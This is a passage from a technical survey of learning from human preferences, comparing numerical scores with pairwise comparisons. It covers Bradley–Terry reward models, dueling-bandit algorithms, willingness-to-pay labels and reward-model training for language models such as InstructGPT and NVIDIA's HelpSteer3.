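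Subtraction only corrects for a constant difference in severity. Raters may also spread their marks differently, or be inconsistent with one another in ways too irregular to model. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, use a small puzzle to disprove the common view among people who collect ratings that only the order of such marks is worth keeping. Two reviewers are randomly assigned one paper each. Each reviewer gives better papers higher marks, but the rule they use to turn quality into marks is otherwise unknown. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so there is no order to use, and a method that ignores the marks can only guess at random which paper is better. Always picking the paper with the higher mark is no safer, because if one reviewer never goes below 0.6 out of 1 and the other never goes above 0.4, the lenient reviewer's paper wins whatever its quality.

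Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-marked paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the marks. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it receives 0.9 and the worse one receives 0.1. If the strict reviewer gets it, the marks are 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is wider when the better paper has the higher mark, so the method is more likely to follow the marks when they rank the papers correctly. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, it picks the better paper 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or 54% overall. They prove that the method beats a coin toss for any two rules.

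Even badly calibrated scores therefore carry more information than a ranking. But four points above chance is a small gain, and a single such reviewer who read both papers would rank them correctly. Wang and Shah limit their claim to work like peer review, where people take their time. They note that in quick paid tasks, a rater's scores may not even agree with that rater's own ranking.

### One large improvement against two small ones

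Whitfill and Slocum object that comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much, a problem that would remain even if annotators never made a mistake. For example, suppose two models answer the same three prompts. On one, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100. On each of the other two, B has slightly better style, worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is better by 99.6 in total.

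They derive an impossibility theorem from this. No algorithm that is given only which of two responses to a prompt is better can always select the model its developer would most prefer. The proof uses two developers and two models. The models differ on two prompts, and each model has the better response to one of them. The developers agree on which responses are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparison data are identical, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change that. Any algorithm must therefore give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

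The theorem has several assumptions:

- The developer has a single, consistent set of preferences over whole models, which is equivalent to valuing a model by adding up rewards over prompts. Disagreement between people plays no part.
- Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.
- A label reports a fixed preference, so the same pair would always get the same label.
- The developer can choose only from a limited set of models. If every model were possible, comparisons would be enough, because the best model would simply give the best response to each prompt.

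The last assumption is realistic, since a network has limited capacity and the KL penalty keeps it near the starting model. To test for such trade-offs in real training, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training traded worse results on some prompts for better results on others, without any information about which prompts mattered.

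However, the theorem proves only that an algorithm limited to comparisons must fail for some preferences. It doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments to measure how much better one response is than another. Annotators placed the better response on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Some of the data used a reference improvement, assigned a value of 1, as the unit instead of a dollar.

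In one example with a high value, the worse response to a question about data structures was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and one was a little more formal and informative.

The trainer then fits a reward r so that differences in reward match the stated sums. If w is the sum for moving from response y to response y′ on prompt x, training minimises

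( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

averaged over the data. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with complete data, and with money worth the same to the annotator at every level, maximising this reward always selects the preferred model.

This measure is cardinal but still relative. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions rank all models identically if they differ only by the same positive factor for every prompt and a separate constant for each prompt. To make trade-offs, a trainer therefore needs the distance between responses, on a scale that holds across prompts. This result supports numerical feedback but gives no reason to judge outputs one at a time.

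The annotators reported that naming a sum took only 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison, but this figure is anecdotal. There were only five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's sums by that person's standard deviation to put them on one scale. On a small set that several annotators labelled, agreement was about 67%.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether a model could predict the sums. They trained one model on the sums and another with DPO on the plain comparisons, then measured how well each predicted the sums for new pairs. The first model's squared error was about 56% lower. Training on the sums would not have helped if they had been noise, so annotators must have been responding to something regular in the text. But the test favours the first model, which was trained on the quantity it had to predict, and it does not show that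 the sums measure what an improvement is really worth.

Three experiments compare DPO with a version that trains on the sums. The most direct one used pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model they prefer overall. Training on the sums favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the sums were right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (both counted as right in the few cases where the annotator was indifferent). Comparisons therefore usually led to the right model, and the sums corrected slightly under half of DPO's errors. The result warrants some caution because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

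The second experiment replaced annotators with a reward model. One version learned from the exact difference between the reward model's two scores, and the other learned only from which score was higher. Learning from the differences produced a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows the value of exact differences, but human estimates are much less exact.

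The third experiment used the annotators' sums in ordinary training, and the gains were smaller.

| Measure | DPO | Training on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs where the difference is mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs where the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

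The pattern fits the theory. Training on sums hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but it got more of the important pairs right and fewer of the pairs about style. (Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the pairs into substance and style.) However, neither model ranks the preferred response higher much more often than the 50% expected by chance. With a larger KL penalty, both methods scored 34%. The Arena-Hard gain is more than half in relative terms but only about two more wins per hundred, and the benchmark counts wins without weighting them by importance.

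### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model reply that people are not perfectly consistent, and that they waver more when two responses are close. If 99% of people choose the corrected medical answer and 55% choose the better-worded poem, the model converts these shares into reward differences of 4.6 and 0.2, and training will favour the medical correction. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it treats every label as a fixed preference and so leaves out this variation.

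The reply assumes that the less is at stake, the more people waver. Whitfill and Slocum's example of an obvious spelling mistake is a counterexample, because nearly everyone will choose the corrected version although the improvement is tiny. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a study of how people choose between options, gives a general reason. For a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare when their features are similar, and easiest when one is at least as good in every respect. Both conditions hold for two texts that differ by one misspelled word. When people compare two long answers, one more accurate and the other clearer, neither condition holds, and they may split 60 to 40 even if the choice has serious consequences. A share of votes therefore reflects both how much better a response is and how easily people can see that it is better.

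Comparisons measure large differences poorly, even if wavering does reflect importance. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an improvement of 0.2 wins 55% of the time, an improvement of 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and an improvement of 100 practically never loses. No realistic number of comparisons could distinguish 10 from 100, and the medical example depends on differences of that size.

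Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025) that preference datasets seldom repeat a pair, so a reward model can learn how strong a preference is only by generalising from one pair to similar ones. For example, if short answers beat long ones in 70% of many different pairs, the model can learn a moderate preference for short answers without seeing any pair twice. Generalising works less well for a rare kind of error.

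Whitfill and Slocum also offer a weaker argument. They report that the distribution of stated sums is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model assumes a logistic error in the choice between two given responses. It doesn't specify how the true differences vary over a whole dataset, because that variation depends on which pairs the researchers collected.

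The reply is partly right, because choice frequencies do indicate how strong a preference is when the options are close and similar choices come up often. But when everyone notices an improvement, they all choose it whether it is trivial or vital, so the frequencies can't measure its size.

### Other ways to ask how strong a preference is

Annotators can express how strongly they prefer one response over another without giving a number. Many companies already let them say "slightly better" or "much better", but don't make full use of the answers. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the team behind the language model Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

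Liu and colleagues propose reading the levels as shares of the population. Under their guideline, "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people would prefer the response. The trainer then uses a target of 0.75 instead of the 1 used for a plain comparison, and the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. A tie has a target of 0.5 and pulls the two rewards together, so the trainer no longer has to discard ties. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels make the reward model less likely to fit noise if annotators' labels match the true shares on average. In their experiments, models trained on finer labels were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

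This is an efficient way to collect choice frequencies, since one annotator estimates what would otherwise take many votes. But it has the same weakness as choice frequencies, which don't show how much better the preferred response is. If two responses differ only by one corrected spelling mistake, an annotator following the guideline should answer "nearly everyone would prefer this", although in ordinary English the corrected response is only "slightly better".

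Another approach is the "distinguishability query" in *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It shows a person two pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of what a robot or simulated agent did. The person says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory in that pair only. This spares people the harder comparison and indicates which of the two preferences is stronger.

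Both answers are ordinal, but together such answers can produce a cardinal scale. If a person judges the step from A to B to be as large as the step from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C, and further questions can halve each step again. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine the rewards up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to comparisons of responses but not to comparisons of the differences between them, so an annotator can avoid its limits without giving a number. However, two responses may again be easier to tell apart because they are similar in other features, not because they differ greatly in value.

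Kaufmann and colleagues try to rank comparisons by strength of preference without asking annotators for the ranking. Their method, ResponseRank, relies on a sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered. Because some annotators are faster than others, it ranks comparisons only within groups where the sign is likely to mean the same thing, such as one annotator's answers. It then trains the reward model so that stronger preferences get larger reward differences.

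Take a group with two comparisons, and call the reward differences between winner and loser u for the stronger preference and v for the weaker one. The method gives this ranking the probability

e^u / (e^u + e^v + 1) × e^v / (e^v + 1)

The formula gives about 49% when u is 2 and v is 1, and about 22% when the values are swapped, so training pushes the stronger preference toward the larger difference. The 1 in each denominator represents a difference of zero, which every winner has to beat. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

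With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a set of real preferences from 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations for each pair. They measured success on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the right response. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in other answers, which obscured the time they spent choosing. The annotators' own labels, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators worked best. It added 3.0 points and let the method match Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs.

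Agreement among annotators is a choice frequency, so this result supports the Bradley–Terry reply more than it supports asking people how strongly they feel. However, this information is expensive because four people had to judge each pair. The same budget could have paid for single judgments on four times as many pairs.

Trainers can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with an existing reward model supplying the true scores. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than ones trained on same-prompt pairs, and the gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were very similar. Such comparisons might help a learner identify which prompts matter more. It is less clear that people can make them, since it is odd to ask whether a piece of tax advice is better than a poem.

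### Collecting both kinds of feedback

Scores and comparisons of the same responses carry slightly different information, so a trainer may want both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score each of two responses on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. The stated preferences correlated closely (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness scores. But a coarse scale loses small differences that a comparison can record. When two responses had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

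They trained reward models from the same starting model on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse response.

| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness marks | 93.0 |
| Marks first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

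Comparisons worked better when they included the strength of the preference, scores worked slightly better still, and combining scores with comparisons worked best. The differences are small, but the benchmark probably understates the value of scores, because it measures only whether a model picks the better response, not how accurately it predicts the gap between the two.

In this study annotators gave both kinds of feedback on everything. A learner that chooses what to try next could be more selective. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study a bandit in which the learner does two things in every round. It picks one option and sees its reward, and it picks a pair of options and sees which one wins. Regret has two parts to match, and a weight α between 0 and 1 sets their relative cost:

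total regret = α × (regret from rewards) + (1 − α) × (regret from duels)

To rule out a poor option, the learner needs an amount of evidence against it that grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds. Evidence from rewards and evidence from duels add together, and each source incurs a fixed amount of regret per unit of evidence. For any one option, the learner therefore minimizes regret by getting all the evidence from the source with less regret per unit.

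Let Δ be the amount by which the best option's average reward exceeds the poor option's, and let ε be the best option's margin over an even chance in a duel between them. In the simplified form of the result, the regret that a poor option must cause is, up to a constant factor, log T times the smaller of

α/Δ and (1 − α)/ε

Suppose a company is choosing among three coding assistants. The reward is whether the code passes its tests, and in a duel a user picks which of two programs they prefer. Assistant A is the best. Assistant B's pass rate is 0.20 lower than A's, but its code is attractive, so A beats it in only 55% of duels. Assistant C's pass rate is only 0.02 lower than A's, but its code is hard to read, and A beats it in 70% of duels. With α at 0.5, the regret in multiples of log T is as follows.

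| | Using rewards | Using duels | Using the cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out B | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Ruling out C | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 27.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

A learner using only tests would incur nearly all its regret from C, and one using only users would incur most of its regret from B. If the two learners did not share their findings, their combined regret would be 40.

But the learner doesn't know in advance which source will add less regret for each option. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give two algorithms. The simpler one keeps a single list of candidates and removes an option as soon as either the rewards or the duels give enough evidence against it. The better one, DecoFusion, explores with only one source in each round. When it tests a doubtful option through rewards, it duels the apparent best option with itself, which should add no regret. When it tests the doubtful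 option in a duel, it collects its reward from the apparent best option. It chooses between the two at random, exploring by duel with probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). When α is 0.75, so that regret from rewards counts three times as much as regret from duels, the algorithm explores by duel 90% of the time.

DecoFusion's regret matches the simplified lower bound up to a constant factor, provided that the best option is the most efficient opponent for exposing each poor option. If one type of feedback incurs no regret, total regret stops growing with the number of rounds. In one simulation, DecoFusion had about 1/41 of the regret of the simpler algorithm, which had 81% less regret than a version that kept separate lists for rewards and duels.

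The result does not extend directly to training on the responses to a prompt, because it treats each option separately and a language model can write far too many responses to do that. It also assumes that an option with a higher average reward always wins more than half its duels against an option with a lower one. If users preferred B's attractive code to A's working code, A would do better on the tests but B would win more duels, and the company would have to decide which measure to trust before it could save anything by combining them.

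## The case for fitting a reward to comparisons and training on it

The company in the last example could observe test results as well as users' choices. A company that observes only choices can still calculate rewards from them and give those rewards to its learning algorithm. Supporters of this approach agree that people should compare outputs instead of scoring them, but deny that the algorithm therefore has to learn from comparisons too.

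### Counting a win as a payoff

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, wanted to reuse the many existing algorithms for ordinary bandits instead of inventing new ones for duels. Option values lie between 0 and 1 and, as in the problem that Gajane and Urvoy studied, the learner earns the average of the two it picks but sees only which one wins. If the two options are worth u and v in some round, the second wins with probability

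(1 + v − u) / 2

so an advantage of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning.

The simplest conversion counts a win as a payoff of 1 and a loss as 0. But an option may win 80% of its duels because it is good or because it keeps meeting weak opponents. If the opponents change as the learner learns, the average payoffs change too, and most bandit algorithms assume that they stay the same. Ailon and his co-authors' algorithm, Doubler, deals with this by fixing the mix of opponents for long stretches:

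1. Divide the rounds into epochs of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on.
2. In every round of an epoch, draw the first option at random from a fixed list. At the start, the list holds one arbitrary option.
3. Let an ordinary bandit algorithm pick the second option, and pay it 1 if that option wins and 0 if it loses.
4. When the epoch ends, make a new list of all the second options picked during it, repeats included. Restart the bandit algorithm and begin the next epoch.

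Suppose three options are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the options on the list are worth 0.5 on average. Against options from the list, the three win 65%, 55% and 40% of their duels. The bandit algorithm therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem with the same best option and every gap halved. Each list copies the previous epoch's picks, so the opponents improve along with the algorithm, and eventually the best option mostly duels itself.

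The restarts add some regret. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows as log T, Doubler's grows as the square of log T, because the algorithm starts learning again in each of about log₂ T epochs. In 10,000 rounds there are 13 epochs. If their regrets are in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13, the total is 91, or seven times the last epoch's regret. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows as √T, the restarts increase regret by only a constant factor, because the total is never more than about 3.4 times the last epoch's regret.

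In return, Doubler can use the same information about how options are related as the ordinary algorithm, while Interleaved Filter uses none. If each option is described by d numbers and its value is a weighted sum of them, some bandit algorithms have regret that depends on d, even with infinitely many options. Doubler turns these into algorithms for duels, which removes one obstacle to using duels on a language model's responses.

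Ailon and colleagues also describe two relatives of Doubler. MultiSBM runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible opponent and avoids the extra logarithm over a long enough time. Sparring runs two bandit algorithms against each other and gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound on Sparring's regret when the options' average values are constant, because each algorithm's rewards depend on what the other is learning. But Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated settings, which had six options and up to 32,000 rounds, beating Interleaved Filter as well as Doubler and MultiSBM.

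Conversely, an algorithm for duels can solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice its own regret, so duels can't be much easier than rewards, and Doubler and MultiSBM show that they aren't much harder. These proofs assume that the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in value. All three algorithms also need a new comparison in every round, which is expensive for a company that pays annotators.

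### Asking only when the reward is in doubt

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) presents a way to run a reward-based algorithm for many rounds with a limited number of comparisons. The learner produces whole trajectories, such as a robot's attempts at washing dishes. A person comparing two trajectories prefers the first with a probability that depends on the difference between their rewards. The function that turns this difference into a probability is called the link function, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function.

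Between the learner and the person, they place a program called the preference-to-reward interface. The learner submits a trajectory and gets back a number, as it would if the reward were observable. The program works like this:

1. Start with a set of plausible reward functions that includes the true one. Let the learner act at random once, and keep this trajectory as a baseline.
2. When the learner submits a trajectory, use each plausible function to calculate how much better or worse it is than the baseline.
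3. If the results nearly agree, return any one of them as the reward, without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, have people compare the trajectory with the baseline many times. Use the link function to convert its share of wins into a difference in reward, and return that.
5. Discard the functions that fit the measured differences badly.

Suppose a robot's reward is the number of plates it washes minus a penalty for each glass it breaks, and the penalty could be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program scores each trajectory relative to a baseline in which the robot washes one plate and breaks nothing. If the robot washes three plates and breaks nothing, all four possible reward functions give a score of 2, so the program returns 2. If it washes three plates but breaks a glass, the functions give 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the program needs people to compare the trajectory with the baseline. If they prefer the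 trajectory in 73 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in reward at 1, so the penalty must be 1. The program can then score any number of plates and glasses without more comparisons.

The fixed baseline supplies the zero point that comparisons leave undetermined.

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best one using no more trajectories than the same algorithm would need with true rewards. The number of human comparisons is at most of the order of

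d² / (α² g²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here g is the largest error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate, which shrinks as ε does, and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The quantity d, known as the eluder dimension, measures how complicated the reward might be. It is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which each one's reward is still in doubt after all the earlier ones have been scored. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features with unknown weights, d is around 20. At most d trajectories lead to a question, and each takes about d/(α²g²) comparisons to measure accurately.

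The formula does not include the amount of training, so a learner that needs ten times as many trajectories because its environment is harder to explore does not need more comparisons. The number of comparisons can still be large. With d at 20 and both α and g at 0.1, the formula gives 4 million. The saving depends on the reward being simpler than the environment. If every action in every situation has its own unrelated reward, the bound on comparisons grows with the square of the number of these rewards, while the bound on trajectories grows only in proportion to that number.

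The slope matters because comparisons measure large differences in reward badly. The logistic curve's slope is 0.105 at a difference of 2 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5. If rewards can differ by 5 instead of 2, the bound rises about 250-fold.

Wang, Liu and Jin compare the interface with two simpler designs. A learner could ask for a comparison after every trajectory, but the human work would grow with training, and training would have to pause each time. Alternatively, the trainer could learn the whole reward function first. Without good initial data, that requires finding all the trajectories that might matter, which is at least as hard as the original learning problem. The interface avoids this because the learner finds those trajectories as it trains.

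### Why the link function matters

The interface converts shares of wins into rewards, so it needs the link function. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that this is unavoidable by constructing a case where even perfect knowledge of people's choices isn't enough to determine the rewards. Of three outcomes, people prefer the good one to the middling one 70% of the time, the middling one to the poor one 80%, and the good one to the poor one 90.3%. Two curves fit these figures exactly but imply different rewards: the logistic curve, and a curve that rises in a straight line until the difference in reward reaches 0.3 and then becomes less steep.

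| | Logistic curve | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Middling outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Poor outcome | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| 61% chance of good, 39% of poor | −0.024 | +0.005 |

(The published proof swaps the two probabilities by mistake.) The learner must choose between the gamble in the last row and a guaranteed middling outcome. It should take the guaranteed outcome if the logistic curve is correct and gamble if the bent line is. More comparisons of the three outcomes would not help it decide, because both curves predict the same answers.

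The second proof shows that the method works only if people are inconsistent, and become steadily less so as the difference between outcomes grows. Suppose instead that people always choose the better outcome, however slight its advantage, so that the link function jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope anywhere else. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the good, middle and poor outcomes then fit the choices perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. An even chance of good or poor is worth −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, so again the learner can't tell whether to gamble or take the middle outcome. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem also depends on the assumption that people are perfectly consistent.

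The first proof should worry a trainer less than the second. Its two curves lead to different choices only when the chance of the good outcome is between 60% and 62%, so using a slightly wrong curve may do little harm. In the second proof, the comparisons don't determine how large a chance would justify the gamble.

### Training a reward model for language

Trainers of language models mostly learn the reward first, a design that Wang, Liu and Jin considered impractical without good data. They can do this because a language model already writes reasonable responses before reinforcement learning begins, so they can collect useful comparisons at the start.

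Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. To make a reward model, the researchers took a language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next token, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They trained it to minimise

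−log P(y₁ beats y₂)

averaged over all pairs, where y₁ is the response that the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other one and P is the Bradley–Terry probability, calculated from the model's two scores. The training therefore looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

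Because a reward fitted to comparisons has no fixed zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged 0. They then used PPO to train the language model, which wrote one response to each sampled prompt. The reward model scored each response, and no person judged it.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, since nine ranked responses contain 36 of them. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that ranking K responses can reduce the number of questions by a factor of about K, if each ranking is as informative as K/2 independent comparisons. They doubt that people's rankings are this informative, and the InstructGPT data support that doubt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking were strongly correlated, so they had to process each ranking as one unit.

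Fitting a reward model is also quite different from ranking chess players, although both use the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast it with a public contest in which 130 chatbots were compared 1.7 million times, with each appearing in more than 26,000 comparisons. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one, so N responses give about N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N. The reward model works only because it generalises from each comparison to similar texts.

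InstructGPT's reward model predicted a person's choices about as well as another person would. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. The reward model matched the choices of contractors it had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

### How many responses a set of labels can score

A reward model can score any number of responses, but the number in published training runs is often not very large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, released a full training recipe and a dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses, each judged by three to five people. Their best model used the 32,413 pairs in English. At each training step, the language model wrote four responses to each of 64 prompts, and the best version came after 430 steps, or about 110,000 responses.

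| | InstructGPT | HelpSteer3 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with human comparisons | 33,000 | 32,413 |
| Responses that people compared | 132,000 to 297,000 | about 65,000 |
| Responses scored in one training run | 256,000 | about 110,000 |
| Responses scored for each one compared | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.7 |

In a single run, the reward model scored fewer than twice as many responses as people had read, so annotators would have had only somewhat more to read if they had judged the training responses directly.

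Most of the saving comes from reusing the same labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with and without some ordinary text mixed in, and used one reward model for all six. It scored about 1.5 million responses in total, or between 5 and 12 for each response that people compared. The NVIDIA team tried two learning rates, and with one of them training collapsed at around step 140, after some 36,000 responses that nobody had spent time judging. Because the dataset is public, other teams can also train on it without buying labels.

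A reward model also saves time, because training does not have to wait for annotators. Each of the 430 steps required scores for 256 new responses before the next could begin. If annotators had taken a day to score each batch, the run would have lasted 14 months.

Fitting a reward model adds little computation to the reinforcement learning. Training the English reward model took 24 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight processors), and the reinforcement learning took 900. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, scoring a response takes about as much computation as generating one token. With this training, the language model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

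### What remains of the dueling-bandit premise

Yue and colleagues argued for learning from duels because nobody could measure the reward. People still can't measure it when a trainer uses a reward model, and they still only compare responses. But this is a difficulty only while the trainer collects data. During training, the reward model computes a reward for each new response with very little compute. A trainer can therefore accept all the claims about human judgment in the dueling-bandit literature and still use an algorithm designed for rewards.

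The argument is weaker for a live search engine. Clicks are free, so fitting a reward saves little on labelling, and users' tastes or the documents may change after the company has fitted it.

For language models, the approach assumes that one number can account for people's preferences, that the link function is about right, and that the reward model is accurate on responses that differ from the ones people compared. If people's preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits them, and Wang, Liu and Jin treat that case as a game between two policies instead.

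Common practice departs furthest from the preference-to-reward interface on the last assumption. The interface keeps many plausible reward functions and queries a person when those functions disagree. The usual pipeline keeps one reward model. That model scores any text, including text unlike its training data, and a policy in training may learn to exploit its errors. Trainers can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and fitting the reward again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this cycle, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

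The NVIDIA experiment shows that a reward can carry over to a new model. Annotators compared responses from 17 language models, none of which was the Llama model that the team later trained. The gain on Arena-Hard suggests that the reward model's scores were still meaningful for Llama's responses. The reward model was built from that same Llama model, which may have helped.

### Alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss

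Some reward models write a critique of a response before scoring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares these with Bradley–Terry models on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the right response. Trained on the same English data, the critique-writing model scored 82.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9 for the Bradley–Terry model, and 73.4 on JudgeBench, compared with 73.7. Averaging its scores over 32 critiques raised its results to 84.1 and 77.1. But it took 2,074 node-hours to train, compared with 24 for the Bradley–Terry model, and each critique needs more than 100 times as much computation as a plain score. The NVIDIA team concluded that this was too much computation for reinforcement learning and that critique-writing models were more suitable for evaluating small samples.

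Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. It can do this even if it predicts the wrong winning percentages.

One method splits each pair and labels the preferred response "won" and the other "lost". It then fits any standard classifier to predict the label from a single response, and uses the classifier's log-odds of "won" as the reward. An excellent response is labeled "lost" if it was paired with a better one, but over many pairs, good responses win more often than bad ones. The Doubler algorithm relies on the same fact when it rewards an option for beating an opponent drawn from a fixed list.

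Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models as annotators, which let them control how many labels were wrong. To measure success, they had the language model write 500 responses to a prompt and checked the true score of the one the new reward model ranked highest. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less when labels were poor, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

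Human labels probably contain more errors than that. If every InstructGPT comparison had a correct answer and contractors made mistakes independently, their 73% agreement rate would imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time. Having several annotators label each pair, as in the NVIDIA dataset, would reduce the error rate and might favour Bradley–Terry again.

The test also suits order-preserving rewards particularly well, because choosing the best of 500 responses uses only the order of their rewards. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the distances between rewards. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a classifier gives them 0, 1 and 4. The order is correct, so the third response would still be chosen as the best. But with β at 0.5, the true rewards would multiply the third response's probability relative to the second's by e², or about 7, while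 the classifier's rewards would multiply it by e⁶, or about 400. A larger β could correct for rewards that are all stretched equally, but here one gap is right and the other is three times too wide.

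## The case for training only on differences between responses

A reward model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary constant in its scores for each prompt, but PPO trains on the score of each individual response. Wu and colleagues object that this lets the constant influence training. They argue that training should use only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

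### How the constant reaches the policy

PPO is a policy gradient method that samples a response from the language model, then changes the model's parameters to make that response more or less likely. The direction and size of the change depend on the response's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. The baseline estimates the average reward the model currently gets on that prompt, so responses with above-average rewards become more likely. PPO gets its baseline from a value network, which learns to predict rewards while the language model trains.

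Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 10 and 9, and two responses to another prompt 0 and −1. For both prompts, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer the first response 73% of the time. The table shows the advantages when the value network still predicts 0 for everything and when it has learned each prompt's average score, assuming the model being trained writes both responses equally often.

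| | Reward | Advantage, baseline of 0 | Advantage, correct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better response | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 1, worse response | 9 | 9 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 2, better response | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, worse response | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

With the untrained value network, PPO strongly reinforces both responses to the first prompt, including the worse one. On the second prompt, it neither reinforces nor penalizes the better response, and it makes the worse one less likely. An algorithm that used only reward differences would train on a gap of 1 for both prompts.

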